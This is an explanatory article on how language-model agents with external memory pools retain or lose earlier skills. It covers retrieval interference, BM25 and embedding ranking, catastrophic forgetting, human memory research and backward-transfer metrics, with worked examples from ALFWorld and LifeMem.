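# Stability, plasticity and backward transfer in agents with retrieval-based memory

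## Agents that learn by storing experience

A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop with an environment. The model reads a description of the situation and writes an action, the environment carries out the action and returns an observation, and the loop repeats until the task ends. In most such agents, the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) stay fixed after deployment, so the agent does not learn from its mistakes on one task before starting the next.

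One popular fix leaves the model's weights alone and adds a memory pool, an external store of past experience. After each task the agent writes to the pool, and before each new task it retrieves a few entries that look relevant and puts them in the prompt. This often helps while the tasks stay alike, but the effect is much less settled when they change. Storing everything the agent wrote about one kind of task does not guarantee that it will keep that ability after moving on to another.

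### One task from start to finish

A common test environment is *ALFWorld* (2020), a simulated household that an agent can navigate entirely in text. The agent gets an instruction and a sentence listing the furniture in view, and replies with short commands. The version in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) allows ten commands, including going to a place, taking an object, opening a container and cleaning one thing with another.

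An agent told to "put a clean bowl in fridge" has to find a bowl, which may mean opening cabinets, then pick it up, wash it at a sink, carry it to the fridge and put it inside. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tests an agent with memory on tasks of this kind, and its set-up is typical.

The agent first turns the new task into a query. Each entry in the pool has a key, which the retriever compares with the query, and a content, which is the text the model reads. In this experiment the key was the old task's instruction together with the first thing the agent saw. The retriever scores every key and returns the k best entries, where k is small (1 in the simplest version). Their content goes into the prompt before the first action. The model then works through the task, writing out some reasoning before each command. When the attempt ends, the agent adds the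 experience to the pool. Hu and colleagues stored failures as well as successes.

The records an agent retrieves from its pool can determine whether it succeeds. In one run, the agent had earlier practised plain placing tasks ("put X in Y") that involved no washing. When it had to put a clean bowl in the fridge, the retriever returned the record of a successful bowl task from that practice. The model found a bowl on the dining table, wrote that "it's reasonable to assume it's clean", put it in the fridge without washing it and failed. An agent whose pool held only clean-and-place experience washed the bowl and succeeded. This is one hand-picked case and doesn't show how often such failures occur, but both runs used the same underlying model, so it does show that the learning is in the stored experience.

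*Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes the cycle as read, act and write, puts the same point into a formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* when its pool is $M_t$. On the right, $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model's probability of that action after reading entry *c*, and $\mu$ is the probability that the retriever picks *c*. The weights are frozen, so $p_{\text{LLM}}$ never changes, but the agent's behaviour still changes because the pool grows and the retrieval probabilities shift with it. An entry for which $\mu$ is zero contributes nothing to the sum, even though it is still in the pool.

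### What goes into an entry

The simplest approach is to store the whole trajectory, which is the full record of actions and observations from one attempt. In ALFWorld, a trajectory typically runs to between 20 and 50 turns. Synapse, a 2023 system for computer control, stores whole trajectories and shows them to the model as worked examples. A stored trajectory is very helpful if the same task recurs, but it also includes every incidental detail of the original episode, such as a bowl that happened not to need washing.

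Other systems first have a language model distil the trajectory into an insight, which is a short general lesson. Hu and colleagues' agent extracted about three insights from a task of putting a bowl on the fridge. One was to check countertops and tables first because portable objects are usually there. *ExpeL* (2023) is the standard example, and it uses both trajectories and insights. It retrieves the k successful trajectories most similar to the current task, and separately has a model maintain a list of insights drawn from many tasks.

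A workflow is a reusable routine that keeps the order of the steps in an episode and drops the details. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives Agent Workflow Memory as an example. Agents can also store skills, which they can execute as well as read. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs as it explores, saves the useful ones in a library and calls them later.

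Papers classify skills differently. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) groups them with workflows as procedural memory, while Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, treat them as separate from memory. For forgetting, the classification matters less than their shared dependence on retrieval, because an agent can't use a stored program when it fails to find it.

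Research on these agents is generally moving towards more abstract memories. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, describes most agents' memory as a set of episodes tied to particular tasks, and says these records need to be turned into guidance for new situations. It also reports that an agent can get worse if its memory pool grows without restriction, because errors in stored entries spread into later attempts. Abstracted memories still need upkeep, though. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* points out that free-form text in a large pool becomes outdated, repetitive and contradictory.

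### Learning one thing after another

Continual learning is the study of systems that encounter tasks in sequence. In the classical version, which Hou and colleagues describe, a learner trains on the current task with little or no data from earlier tasks, and the aim is to do well on every task so far.

An agent that learns by storing experience needs both plasticity, the ability to improve on new tasks from new experience, and stability, the ability to maintain its performance on earlier tasks as it does so. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, an agent that never writes to its memory pool is perfectly stable but learns nothing.

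Researchers track stability and plasticity through transfer between tasks. Suppose an agent practises plain placing and then moves on to clean-and-place. Forward transfer is the effect of the earlier practice on its clean-and-place performance, compared with starting from an empty memory pool. Backward transfer is the change in its plain-placing performance from before the clean-and-place phase to after it. This value is negative if the agent forgets, but it can be positive if the later task teaches something useful for the earlier one.

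Much of the work on agent memory does not address this question. *LifeMem* (2026) notes that studies of lifelong learning in agents have mostly let experience accumulate in a single environment with a fixed set of actions, and Hu and colleagues similarly criticize gains shown within one task or task family. In that setting, new experience has little to conflict with.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

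The conflict between stability and plasticity is much older than language models. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described it in nearly the same terms used today, for networks that sort inputs into categories without a teacher. Such a system must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, but stay stable when irrelevant or endlessly repeated ones arrive. This is difficult because the same machinery has to do both. A later paper, *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explains that too much plasticity makes a system keep losing what it had encoded, while too much stability prevents it from taking in new knowledge.

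They divided the work between two subsystems. The first handles familiar inputs and gradually refines existing categories. They argued that, on its own, it would be either rigid, unable to form new categories, or unstable, constantly rewriting old ones. When an input doesn't fit any existing category well enough, the second subsystem resets the first and starts a search, which can end in a new category. A single parameter, vigilance, sets how close the fit must be. Novel input therefore tends to be stored in a new category, leaving the old ones unchanged.

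Storing new material in a separate place, as Carpenter and Grossberg's network does, closely resembles appending an entry to a memory pool. But Carpenter and Grossberg also worried about retrieving what the network had stored. A search order that suits one body of knowledge, they wrote, can become extremely inefficient once learning has made that body more complex. They designed their network so that a familiar input would reach its category directly, without a search, however many categories there were. A memory pool borrows this separation but doesn't guarantee direct access.

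### Forgetting in weights

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how badly a neural network can forget without any such protection. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment, in which they taught a small network arithmetic. The network first trained on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the first set had dropped to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network answered none of them correctly.

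People forget too. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually, whereas the network's collapsed, which is why the effect is called catastrophic forgetting (or catastrophic interference).

Such networks forget because training adjusts shared weights using only the current examples. For each weight, it computes which direction of change would reduce the error on those examples and moves the weight slightly that way, a step called a gradient update. The calculation leaves out the old examples, so it does not prevent changes that ruin performance on them. Because the network uses the same weights for all the sums, most changes affect something the old sums needed. French stresses that this sharing also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen.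 Early remedies reduced forgetting by making the network's internal representations overlap less, but they also made it generalise less well.

Large language models have this problem too. Hou and colleagues cite work on models with one to seven billion parameters, in which successive rounds of fine-tuning (further training on new material) weakened domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The losses were greater in the larger models in that range.

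Even when knowledge is stored in weights, a failed test doesn't always mean it is gone. French describes networks that seemed to have lost their first task completely but relearned it very quickly, which suggests that some of the knowledge had survived in a form the test couldn't detect. Later work found that much forgetting is more than a loss of access. But this earlier work had already raised the distinction between losing knowledge and losing access to it, which is the important one for memory pools.

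### The case for external memory, and its missing premise

If an agent's weights are frozen, gradient updates cannot overwrite them, so the mechanism behind McCloskey and Cohen's result cannot operate. The agent stores new experience in new entries and leaves the old ones unchanged. After 200 clean-and-place tasks, it still has everything it wrote about plain placing. The agent would seem to be both stable and plastic, since it keeps every old entry and can add any new one.

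*Memento* (2025) presents a frozen model with an external memory as an alternative to fine-tuning an agent, whose dangers it lists as catastrophic forgetting and heavy use of compute and data. Hou and colleagues write that because Voyager's skills are separate, new tasks don't interfere with old ones. An engineer can also open a memory pool, read one record and correct it, whereas nobody can easily find where a particular lesson is stored in a model's weights.

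Storing experience does not change the model itself, so emptying the memory pool returns the agent to what it could do before it stored anything. But keeping an entry in the pool does not guarantee that the agent keeps the ability it gained from that entry. The retriever must still return the entry when it would help, even as the pool fills with other material that competes for the same few places in the prompt.

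Hu and colleagues set the two kinds of learning side by side:

| | Learning in weights | Learning in a memory pool |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier of knowledge | Model weights | External entries |
| Source of interference | Gradient updates overwrite what an old task used | Retrieval brings back irrelevant entries |
| Bottleneck | Capacity of the parameters | Size of the context window |

An agent can't read its whole pool of memories before every task because the context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* concludes that external storage changes the stability-plasticity dilemma without resolving it, because an old memory can drop so far down the retriever's ranking that the agent never sees it. The paper calls this loss of access "functional forgetting". *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) likewise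 describes the dilemma as reappearing in externalised form.

Other objections would hold even if retrieval were perfect. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, grant that a frozen model with a memory seems at first to avoid forgetting, but they argue that its plasticity is limited because it can't adapt to fundamental shifts in its surroundings and its performance degrades as the prompt gets longer. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) adds that such an agent never gets better at what it can do without its memory. These are real limits on how much an agent can learn from a pool of stored experience, but they don't settle whether it keeps what it has learned.

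That depends on whether the premise holds, which has to be tested. It probably holds without special effort when the pool contains a handful of entries about two very different tasks, but it may well not when there are hundreds of similar entries. One can test this by letting the pool fill up with entries from a new task and then giving the agent its old task again.

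## How new entries hide old ones

When a plain-placing task comes back after a run of clean-and-place tasks, the retriever scores the entries in memory, ranks them and returns only the top k. An old entry can help only if it is among them, and even then the model may not follow it.

Later entries do most of their harm at the cut. Write s(q, e) for the score of entry e on query q, and M for the pool. Leaving ties aside, the retriever returns e exactly when

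$$\#\{e' \in M : s(q,e') > s(q,e)\} < k$$

An entry is retrieved when fewer than k other entries score higher. An old entry can match the query very well and still be left out because k others match it slightly better. As long as the scores stay fixed, each new entry either leaves the old entry's rank unchanged or lowers it. With k = 3, the prompt includes the full text of the top three entries and nothing from the fourth.

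A very small pool doesn't have this problem. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) notes that when a pool holds k entries or fewer, the retriever returns all of them, so the scoring method makes no difference. Raising k as the pool grows may not solve the problem, because the extra entries can hurt the model's performance. In tests of *MemCollab* (2026), a method for sharing memory between different models, performance rose and then fell as the agent retrieved more entries, and the peak varied with the task. Its developers chose to retrieve three. The best number also depends on the retriever. On *MINTEval* (2026), a benchmark for long-running agents, it was five with one embedding model and about 50 with another.

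If k is raised far enough, the model receives the whole pool and must select the right item itself. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated model. The model found the right item almost every time among fewer than 100 competitors and almost never among more than 200. Current models can probably handle far more, but a pool that grows without limit will eventually be too large to fit in any prompt.

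### Pollution, competition and dilution

Hu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interference between entries. Retrieval pollution occurs when an irrelevant entry gets into the prompt, as when the bowl record led their agent to skip the washing. Context competition occurs when other entries displace a useful one from the prompt. Memory dilution occurs as the pool grows and relevant entries become harder to find.

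With k = 1, pollution and competition often coincide, because an irrelevant entry takes the only place. With a larger k, either can happen without the other. For example, an agent with k = 3 might retrieve two useful entries and one misleading one, which pollutes the prompt without displacing anything the agent needed. Or three accurate entries might all advise looking for bowls on the countertop and displace the one that explains how to open the fridge. A filter that rejects irrelevant entries would fix the first problem but not the second.

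Dilution makes both more likely, but a large memory alone doesn't cause dilution. A thousand entries about booking flights may never rank near the top for a query about bowls.

### How fast an entry disappears

The following calculation is an illustration, with made-up probabilities. Suppose the pool holds one useful old entry, and each new entry independently has a probability p of outscoring it on the query that needs it. After n additions, the retriever still returns the old entry if at most k − 1 of the newcomers have outscored it, which has probability

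$$P(\text{retrieved}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

With p = 1%, this gives:

| New entries | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | over 99% |
| 400 | 24% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 46% |
| 2,000 | under 0.001% | 0.5% |

Enough new entries can therefore push an old entry out of the top k results, even if each has only a 1% chance of outscoring it. The drop in the old entry's chance of retrieval centres roughly on the point where pn, the expected number of better-scoring entries, reaches k. That happens after 300 additions for k = 3 and 1,000 for k = 10, so raising k delays the loss but does not prevent it.

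Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, prove a general version of this for searches in which a popular topic surrounds a rare one. If the retriever passes on a shortlist of L documents, and a share I of the popular documents is closer to the query than the right answer is, the critical number of popular documents is L/I. Above that number, the chance of finding the right answer falls faster than any power of the number of popular documents. With the figures above, L/I is 3/0.01, or 300.

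Barman and colleagues have a related theorem for memories that retrieve by similarity of meaning. The chance that an entry survives is exp(−μΛ), where μ is the probability that a new entry lands close enough to compete with it and Λ is the expected number of new entries so far. Retention goes to zero if new entries keep arriving forever and μ stays above zero. However, μ may fall to zero if an agent's later tasks produce entries too far from the old one to compete with it.

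### When the new entries resemble each other

The independence assumption is unrealistic for an agent because agents typically add entries in long runs from one kind of task. Two hundred clean-and-place episodes, for example, have nearly identical instructions as their keys. If one of them outscores an old entry on some query, most of the others probably do too.

In the extreme case where all the new entries are near-copies of one another, either none of them outscores the old entry for a given query or all of them do. If none do, the old entry stays in the results however many are added. If all do, it drops out after the kth addition, so with k = 3, three new entries are enough. If each new entry had a 1% chance of outscoring the old one, the old entry would have a 99% chance of remaining after 1,000 additions, compared with 0.3% under independence. Similar new entries therefore leave most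 queries unaffected but quickly push the old entry out of the results for a few. Average performance over many queries can stay high even when the agent has lost one old ability.

Experiments with real text also suggest that close competitors matter. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) stored facts as embeddings and added distractors. With a widely used small embedding model, retrieval failed completely once each target had 20 or more distractors from the same article. Ashrafi and Roth mixed 50 film noir plots with a growing number of action, thriller and crime plots, and measured how often a noir plot's nearest neighbour was also noir. The rate fell below 20% at about 2,000 competitors. For paraphrased questions, the rate was still just under 60% at around 200,000. Noir and crime plots share most of their content and differ in tone, much as "put a bowl in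 the fridge" and "put a clean bowl in the fridge" differ in one word. Returning more results helped only modestly.

Those are document collections, though, and thousands of competing entries is a lot for an agent. Hu and colleagues' simplest pools grew from 200 entries to 400. There is also evidence that similarity among entries is not a reliable general warning sign. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) examined 805 snapshots of agents' pools, covering 13 memory methods and six environments, and found that crowding did not predict collapse.

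That result is compatible with the ranking mechanism, because an entry is hidden when enough other entries score higher on a particular query, and an average over the pool can miss this. But the result should also lower confidence that crowding explains every decline, since an agent's performance may fall over a long run because the pool is full of bad advice, even if retrieval works well.

### Embeddings and keywords

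How a new entry affects old ones depends on how the retriever scores entries. Many retrievers use embeddings, in which a neural network turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the key's. Adding an entry changes neither vector, so an old entry keeps the same score but can fall in rank.

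Retraining the embeddings on user feedback is an exception. Ashrafi and Roth simulated this with 98% of queries going to the popular topic. The rare topic's documents drifted towards the popular ones for about 1,500 steps while retrieval stayed above 80%. Retrieval then dropped below 10% within another 500 steps.

BM25, the keyword formula that Hu and colleagues used throughout, works differently. It adds up a contribution from each query word that an entry contains, and words that are rare in the pool count for more. The weight is called the inverse document frequency. In a common version it is

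$$\text{IDF}(t) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right)$$

where N is the number of entries in the pool and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word t. BM25 multiplies this by a factor that depends on how often the word occurs in the entry and how long the entry is compared with the average.

Suppose 20 of 200 entries contain "fridge", which gives the word a weight of about 2.28. The agent then adds 200 entries that all contain the word, so it appears in 220 of 400 and its weight drops to about 0.60. An old entry that matched the query on "fridge" loses nearly three quarters of the score it got from that word, even though its text hasn't changed.

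This can even change the order of the old entries. Suppose 40 of the original 200 contain "bowl" and none of the new ones do. The weight of "bowl" then rises from 1.60 to 2.29. For a query that contains both words, an old entry that matches only on "fridge" used to rank above one that matches only on "bowl", other things being equal, and now ranks below it. The same effect can protect an old task if its entries contain words that later tasks never use, because those words become more distinctive as the pool grows.

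Studies disagree about whether BM25 forgets. In *The Price of Meaning*, it showed no interference, even as embedding retrieval degraded steadily. It was also poor at finding related material in different words, agreeing with an embedding retriever on only 15.5% of queries. Hu and colleagues found that old entries did become harder to reach under BM25 after a run of tasks filled the pool with near-identical advice. The results probably differ because new entries interfere strongly with BM25's retrieval of old ones when they share the same words, and have little effect otherwise.

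Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, tested this more directly, using 50 travel-planning scenarios. Each had a target entry recording the user's current preference. They added eight entries and varied only how these related to the target. Some were unrelated, some repeated the user's earlier history, and some gave a conflicting value for the same preference. The retriever returned three entries. The table shows how often the target was among them and, when it was, how often the model chose correctly.

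| Eight added entries | BM25: target returned | BM25: right choice if returned | Embeddings: target returned | Embeddings: right choice if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100% | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| Repeated history | 66% | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Conflicting value | 34% | 100% | 54% | 74% |

With BM25, unrelated entries never displaced the target, while conflicting ones displaced it in two cases out of three. With embeddings, even unrelated entries displaced some targets. The number of entries mattered much less. When the pool grew from 3 entries to 135, with no control over how the additions related to the target, the average rate at which agents adopted a valid update fell unevenly from 51% to about 46%.

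In most of these experiments, old history hides a newer update, whereas the concern for an agent returning to an earlier task is that new entries will hide old ones. But both retrievers ranked entries on text alone, without dates, so the order in which the entries arrived should make little difference to which ones they retrieve.

### Hubs, and what a single vector can't return

Some entries are harder to retrieve than others from the start. In any large set of vectors, a few, called hubs, tend to be among the nearest neighbours of very many queries. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software library for detecting and reducing this effect, also defines antihubs, which are not among the nearest neighbours of any query and so never appear in search results. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found that in systems that search for videos from a written description, a small number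 of videos came up extremely often and others never did.

If an agent writes an entry that becomes a hub, that entry takes one of the k retrieval slots for many unrelated queries. An antihub can't be retrieved from the moment the agent stores it, which looks the same as forgetting from the outside. These studies didn't measure agents' memory pools, so it is unknown how much of agents' loss of access comes from hubs.

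Longer vectors give entries more space but also make a few entries more dominant in retrieval, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger in a given pool. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, interference nearly vanished when the vectors had 256 or more effective dimensions. The embedding models that Barman and colleagues examined have 384 to 1,024 nominal dimensions but concentrate most of their variation in about 16. (The exact figure is uncertain, since their later paper gives estimates from about 11 to about 158 for the same model, depending on the method.) *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that hubs become more pronounced as dimension rises.

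There is also a limit on which combinations of entries a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d a retriever needs if, for every possible set of k entries out of n, some query is to return exactly that set. They required a score gap of at least 2γ between the entries returned and the rest. Each set then needs its own query vector, any two of those query vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many such points fit into d dimensions. This gives

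$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The bound is easy to meet for an agent's pool. With γ = 0.1, returning every possible pair out of 1,000 entries requires at least six dimensions, and real embeddings have hundreds. But real models fail on pools much smaller than the bound allows. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short descriptions of people's tastes and asked questions such as who likes a certain food, each with two right answers. The best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two. BM25 did very well, but its score fell by more than 89% when they replaced words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 descriptions at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

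This limit could hurt an agent that needs two lessons together, such as one about washing and one about fridges, when no query it would naturally write retrieves both. A query that exactly matches an entry's key will still find that entry, and the limit applies regardless of an entry's age.

### Finding the step that failed

An agent can fail an old task for reasons unrelated to ranking. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes four conditions that must all hold before stored experience counts as retained learning. The entry must survive in storage (preservation), the retriever must bring it into the prompt (access), the model must use it (utilization), and the agent must perform better as a result (effect). Each condition can be tested fairly directly.

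| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Preservation | Look the entry up in the pool and compare it with the original text |
| Access | Run the old task's query and record the entry's rank against k |
| Utilization | Put the entry into the prompt by hand, then take it out, and compare the agent's actions |
| Effect | Run the same tasks with and without the accumulated memory and compare success rates |

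In the utilization test, the hand-placed entry should replace one of the k entries the retriever chose, because adding it would also lengthen the prompt. If the agent then succeeds, the old entry was still good and the problem was retrieving it. If the agent still fails, a better retriever would not have helped.

The survey describes three interventions for the agent as a whole. Stopping writes shows what new experience adds, blocking reads while leaving the pool intact shows what retrieval adds, and emptying the pool shows how much the stored entries contributed in total.

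The survey also proposes a "weakest-gate hypothesis", that the least reliable of the four conditions limits retention. If so, improving one condition can leave retention unchanged or make it worse. For example, a bigger memory pool improves preservation because the agent has to delete less, but it also makes each old entry compete with more entries at retrieval. *What Should an Agent Remember?* shows the reverse problem in a store that kept only the most recent facts. With room for five facts, the agent could recover 46.8% of those it later needed, and with room for ten it recovered all of them. The missing facts had been dropped before the query, so no retriever could have found them. Losses through edits and deletions are separate from the ranking problem.

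Ding and colleagues' results show how access failures can be distinguished from utilization failures. With BM25 and conflicting entries, the model chose correctly whenever the target was retrieved, so every failure came from the retriever. With embeddings, the model also chose wrongly in about a quarter of the cases where the target was retrieved. The perfect score with BM25 covers only the 17 of 50 scenarios in which it found the target, and those may have been easier. Ding and colleagues note that such conditional rates describe where failures occurred but don't establish a cause.

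### Availability and accessibility in people

Psychologists distinguished between storing a memory and being able to retrieve it long before anyone built such agents. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if its trace is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it. They wanted to know how much of ordinary forgetting is due only to a loss of access.

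In one experiment, 929 high-school students in and around Toronto listened to lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. The words were grouped under category names such as "weapons" (bomb, cannon), with one, two or four words per category. Half the students then got a recall sheet with the category names printed on it, and the other half got a sheet with only blank lines. Because all the students had heard the lists under the same conditions, any difference between the two groups had to arise during recall.

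Students with the category names recalled more words on all nine types of list. On 48-word lists with one word per category, they recalled an average of 19.8 more words, a 126% improvement. Guessing could explain little of this. When the other students later received the category names, they too recalled more words on every list but one, so these additional words must have been stored all along.

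The cues also helped more when the list was longer, which fits the idea that a pool of memories becomes harder to search as it fills. Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment didn't test how later learning affects earlier memories, however. Psychologists call that effect retroactive interference and usually study it by teaching people to associate A with B and then A with C. The 1959 experiment with nonsense syllables and two sets of adjectives used this design. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts it into a test for agents in which an established memory, a legitimate update and a later distractor compete. Ding and colleagues' case, in which old memories obstruct new ones, is called proactive interference.

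In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman and colleagues go further and argue that human and artificial forgetting share a geometric cause. They stored 1,000 facts over 30 simulated days, used a formula to slightly lower the scores of older facts, and measured how steeply recall fell with age. Without distractors, the curve was almost flat, with an exponent of 0.009. Adding 10,000 distractors under the same formula raised the exponent to 0.460, close to the human value of about 0.5.

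The contrast between the two runs is good evidence that competition matters, since a small handicap does no harm until competing entries are close enough for it to make a difference. The match with people is much weaker evidence, because the exponent depends on the number of distractors, its confidence interval runs from 0.354 to 0.644, and the ageing formula was built in from the start.

Human recall also differs from an agent's retrieval in two ways that matter for experiments. First, human recall varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes a study in which people took three recall tests on the same list and recalled only about half the words on all three. A typical retriever gives the same ranking each time it runs the same query on the same pool, so retrying can help only if the query or the pool has changed. Second, Tulving and Pearlstone had to infer from a second test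 that the missing words were still in memory, whereas a researcher studying an agent can check the pool directly.

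## Measuring backward transfer in a shared memory pool

Researchers test whether an agent can still do an old task by giving it the task again and comparing its score with its score before it moved on. The formulas for this comparison come from research on networks that learn by changing their weights. They apply to memory pools with few changes, but the results are easy to misread.

### The accuracy matrix

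*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the standard measures. A learner goes through T tasks in order. A task here is a family of problems, such as plain placing, with a separate test set that the learner never practises on. After each task, the experimenter tests the learner on every task, including those still to come. The scores form an accuracy matrix R, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task j after the learner has finished tasks 1 to i. Column j therefore contains the scores on task j over the whole sequence.

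Three averages summarise the matrix:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar{b}_i\right)$$

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer (BWT) compares the last row with the diagonal, which holds each task's score right after the learner finished it. BWT excludes the final task because no task follows it. Forward transfer (FWT) is the score on each task just before the learner starts it, minus $\bar{b}_i$, the score of an untrained network.

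The term "forward transfer" refers to two different quantities. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* that the formula above measures how well a learner does on a task it hasn't practised. It is often more useful to know whether earlier experience helps the learner gain more from practice. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) measures this by averaging $R_{i,i} - R_i^{\text{ind}}$, where the second term is the score of a separate model trained on task i alone. An agent could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, experience of plain placing might not help an agent's first attempt at clean-and-place, but might still make it better at the task after 200 attempts than it would otherwise have been.

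For forgetting, the choice of starting point matters as well. BWT starts from the score right after a task ended, and Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, argue that this misses part of the loss. They start from the best score the learner ever had on the task. Forgetting of task j after task k is

$$f_j^k = \max_{j \le l < k} R_{l,j} - R_{k,j}$$

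In their example, a learner scores 70% on its first task right after learning it, then 80%, 60% and 50% as three more tasks follow. Backward transfer is −20 points. Forgetting is 30 points, because the second task had raised the score to 80% before the later ones lowered it. A positive f is therefore bad, unlike positive backward transfer. Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the failure to learn new tasks, as the gap on the newest task between the learner's score and that of a reference model trained on all the data so far at once. They use both measures because a learner can reduce one by accepting more of the other.

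### Memory states in place of weights

In an agent with a frozen model, the pool takes the place of the weights. $M_0$ is the empty pool, and $M_i$ is the pool after tasks 1 to i. Then $R_{i,j}$ is the agent's score on task j when it retrieves from $M_i$, and all the formulas above apply unchanged. The starting score $\bar{b}_j$ becomes the score with $M_0$.

Replacing the untrained network with a language model that has an empty pool changes the baseline, because the model may already solve most of the test problems instead of just guessing. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the agent without memory passed 95 of 100 plain-placing tests and 54 of 100 clean-and-place tests. Memory could help the agent pass at most five more plain-placing tests, so the agent has very little to forget on that task.

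With just two tasks, A and then B, Hu and colleagues write the measures as

$$\text{BWT}(A \to B) = \text{Acc}_A(\varnothing \to A \to B) - \text{Acc}_A(\varnothing \to A)$$

$$\text{FWT}(A \to B) = \text{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to A \to B) - \text{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to B)$$

where the brackets give the history of the pool, starting from empty. Their forward transfer is the second of the two kinds, since the agent practises B in both conditions.

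The procedure for a longer sequence is:

1. Run every test set with the empty pool.
2. Let the agent practise task 1, writing to the pool as usual, and save a copy of the pool.
3. Load the copy, switch writing off, and run the test sets.
4. Go back to the saved copy, let the agent practise task 2, and repeat.

Writing to memory has to be off during the tests because otherwise each test attempt adds an entry. Re-testing an old task would then fill the pool with fresh experience of that task, which the later tasks were supposed to have buried. For example, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* ran Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations, in its default mode, which also writes during testing. As a result, the agents with and without memory scored slightly differently before any training, when their scores should have been the same.

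Saving copies of the pool is also safer than reconstructing earlier states from the final pool. If the agent only appends entries, one can recover an earlier state by removing the later entries and rebuilding the index. Once the agent merges or rewrites entries, one can no longer recover the earlier state this way.

BWT needs only the diagonal and the last row, which takes 2T − 1 test runs. Chaudhry's forgetting measure needs every entry on and below the diagonal, which takes T(T + 1)/2 runs. For nine tasks, BWT takes 17 runs and Chaudhry's measure takes 45.

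### A worked example

*LifeMem* includes a matrix of this kind for Synapse, the system that stores whole trajectories, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The agent went through ten environments, but one of them, a set of database exercises, had no test set. Of the remaining nine tasks, the last (Mind2Web, browsing real websites) has no backward transfer because no task followed it. The table lists the other eight in the order the agent met them. The change is the difference between the second and third columns of scores.

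| Task | No memory | Just after learning | At the end | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 10.45% | 48.51% | 44.78% | −3.73 | −7.69% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 10.79% | 35.25% | 35.25% | 0.00 | 0.00% |
| APIBank (calling software tools) | 44.27% | 45.42% | 36.64% | −8.78 | −19.33% |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 26.09% | 26.09% | 25.22% | −0.87 | −3.33% |
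| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | 38.00% | 36.00% | 31.00% | −5.00 | −13.89% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 27.00% | 34.00% | 32.00% | −2.00 | −5.88% |
| ToolQA (database questions) | 73.53% | 71.25% | 68.75% | −2.50 | −3.51% |
| Miniwob++ (simple web pages) | 27.08% | 77.08% | 75.00% | −2.08 | −2.70% |
| **Mean change** | | | | **−3.12** | **−7.04%** |

*LifeMem* reports the figure in the bottom right corner, a backward transfer of −7.04. It divides each task's change by that task's own score just after learning:

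$$\text{BWT}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}}{R_{i,i}}$$

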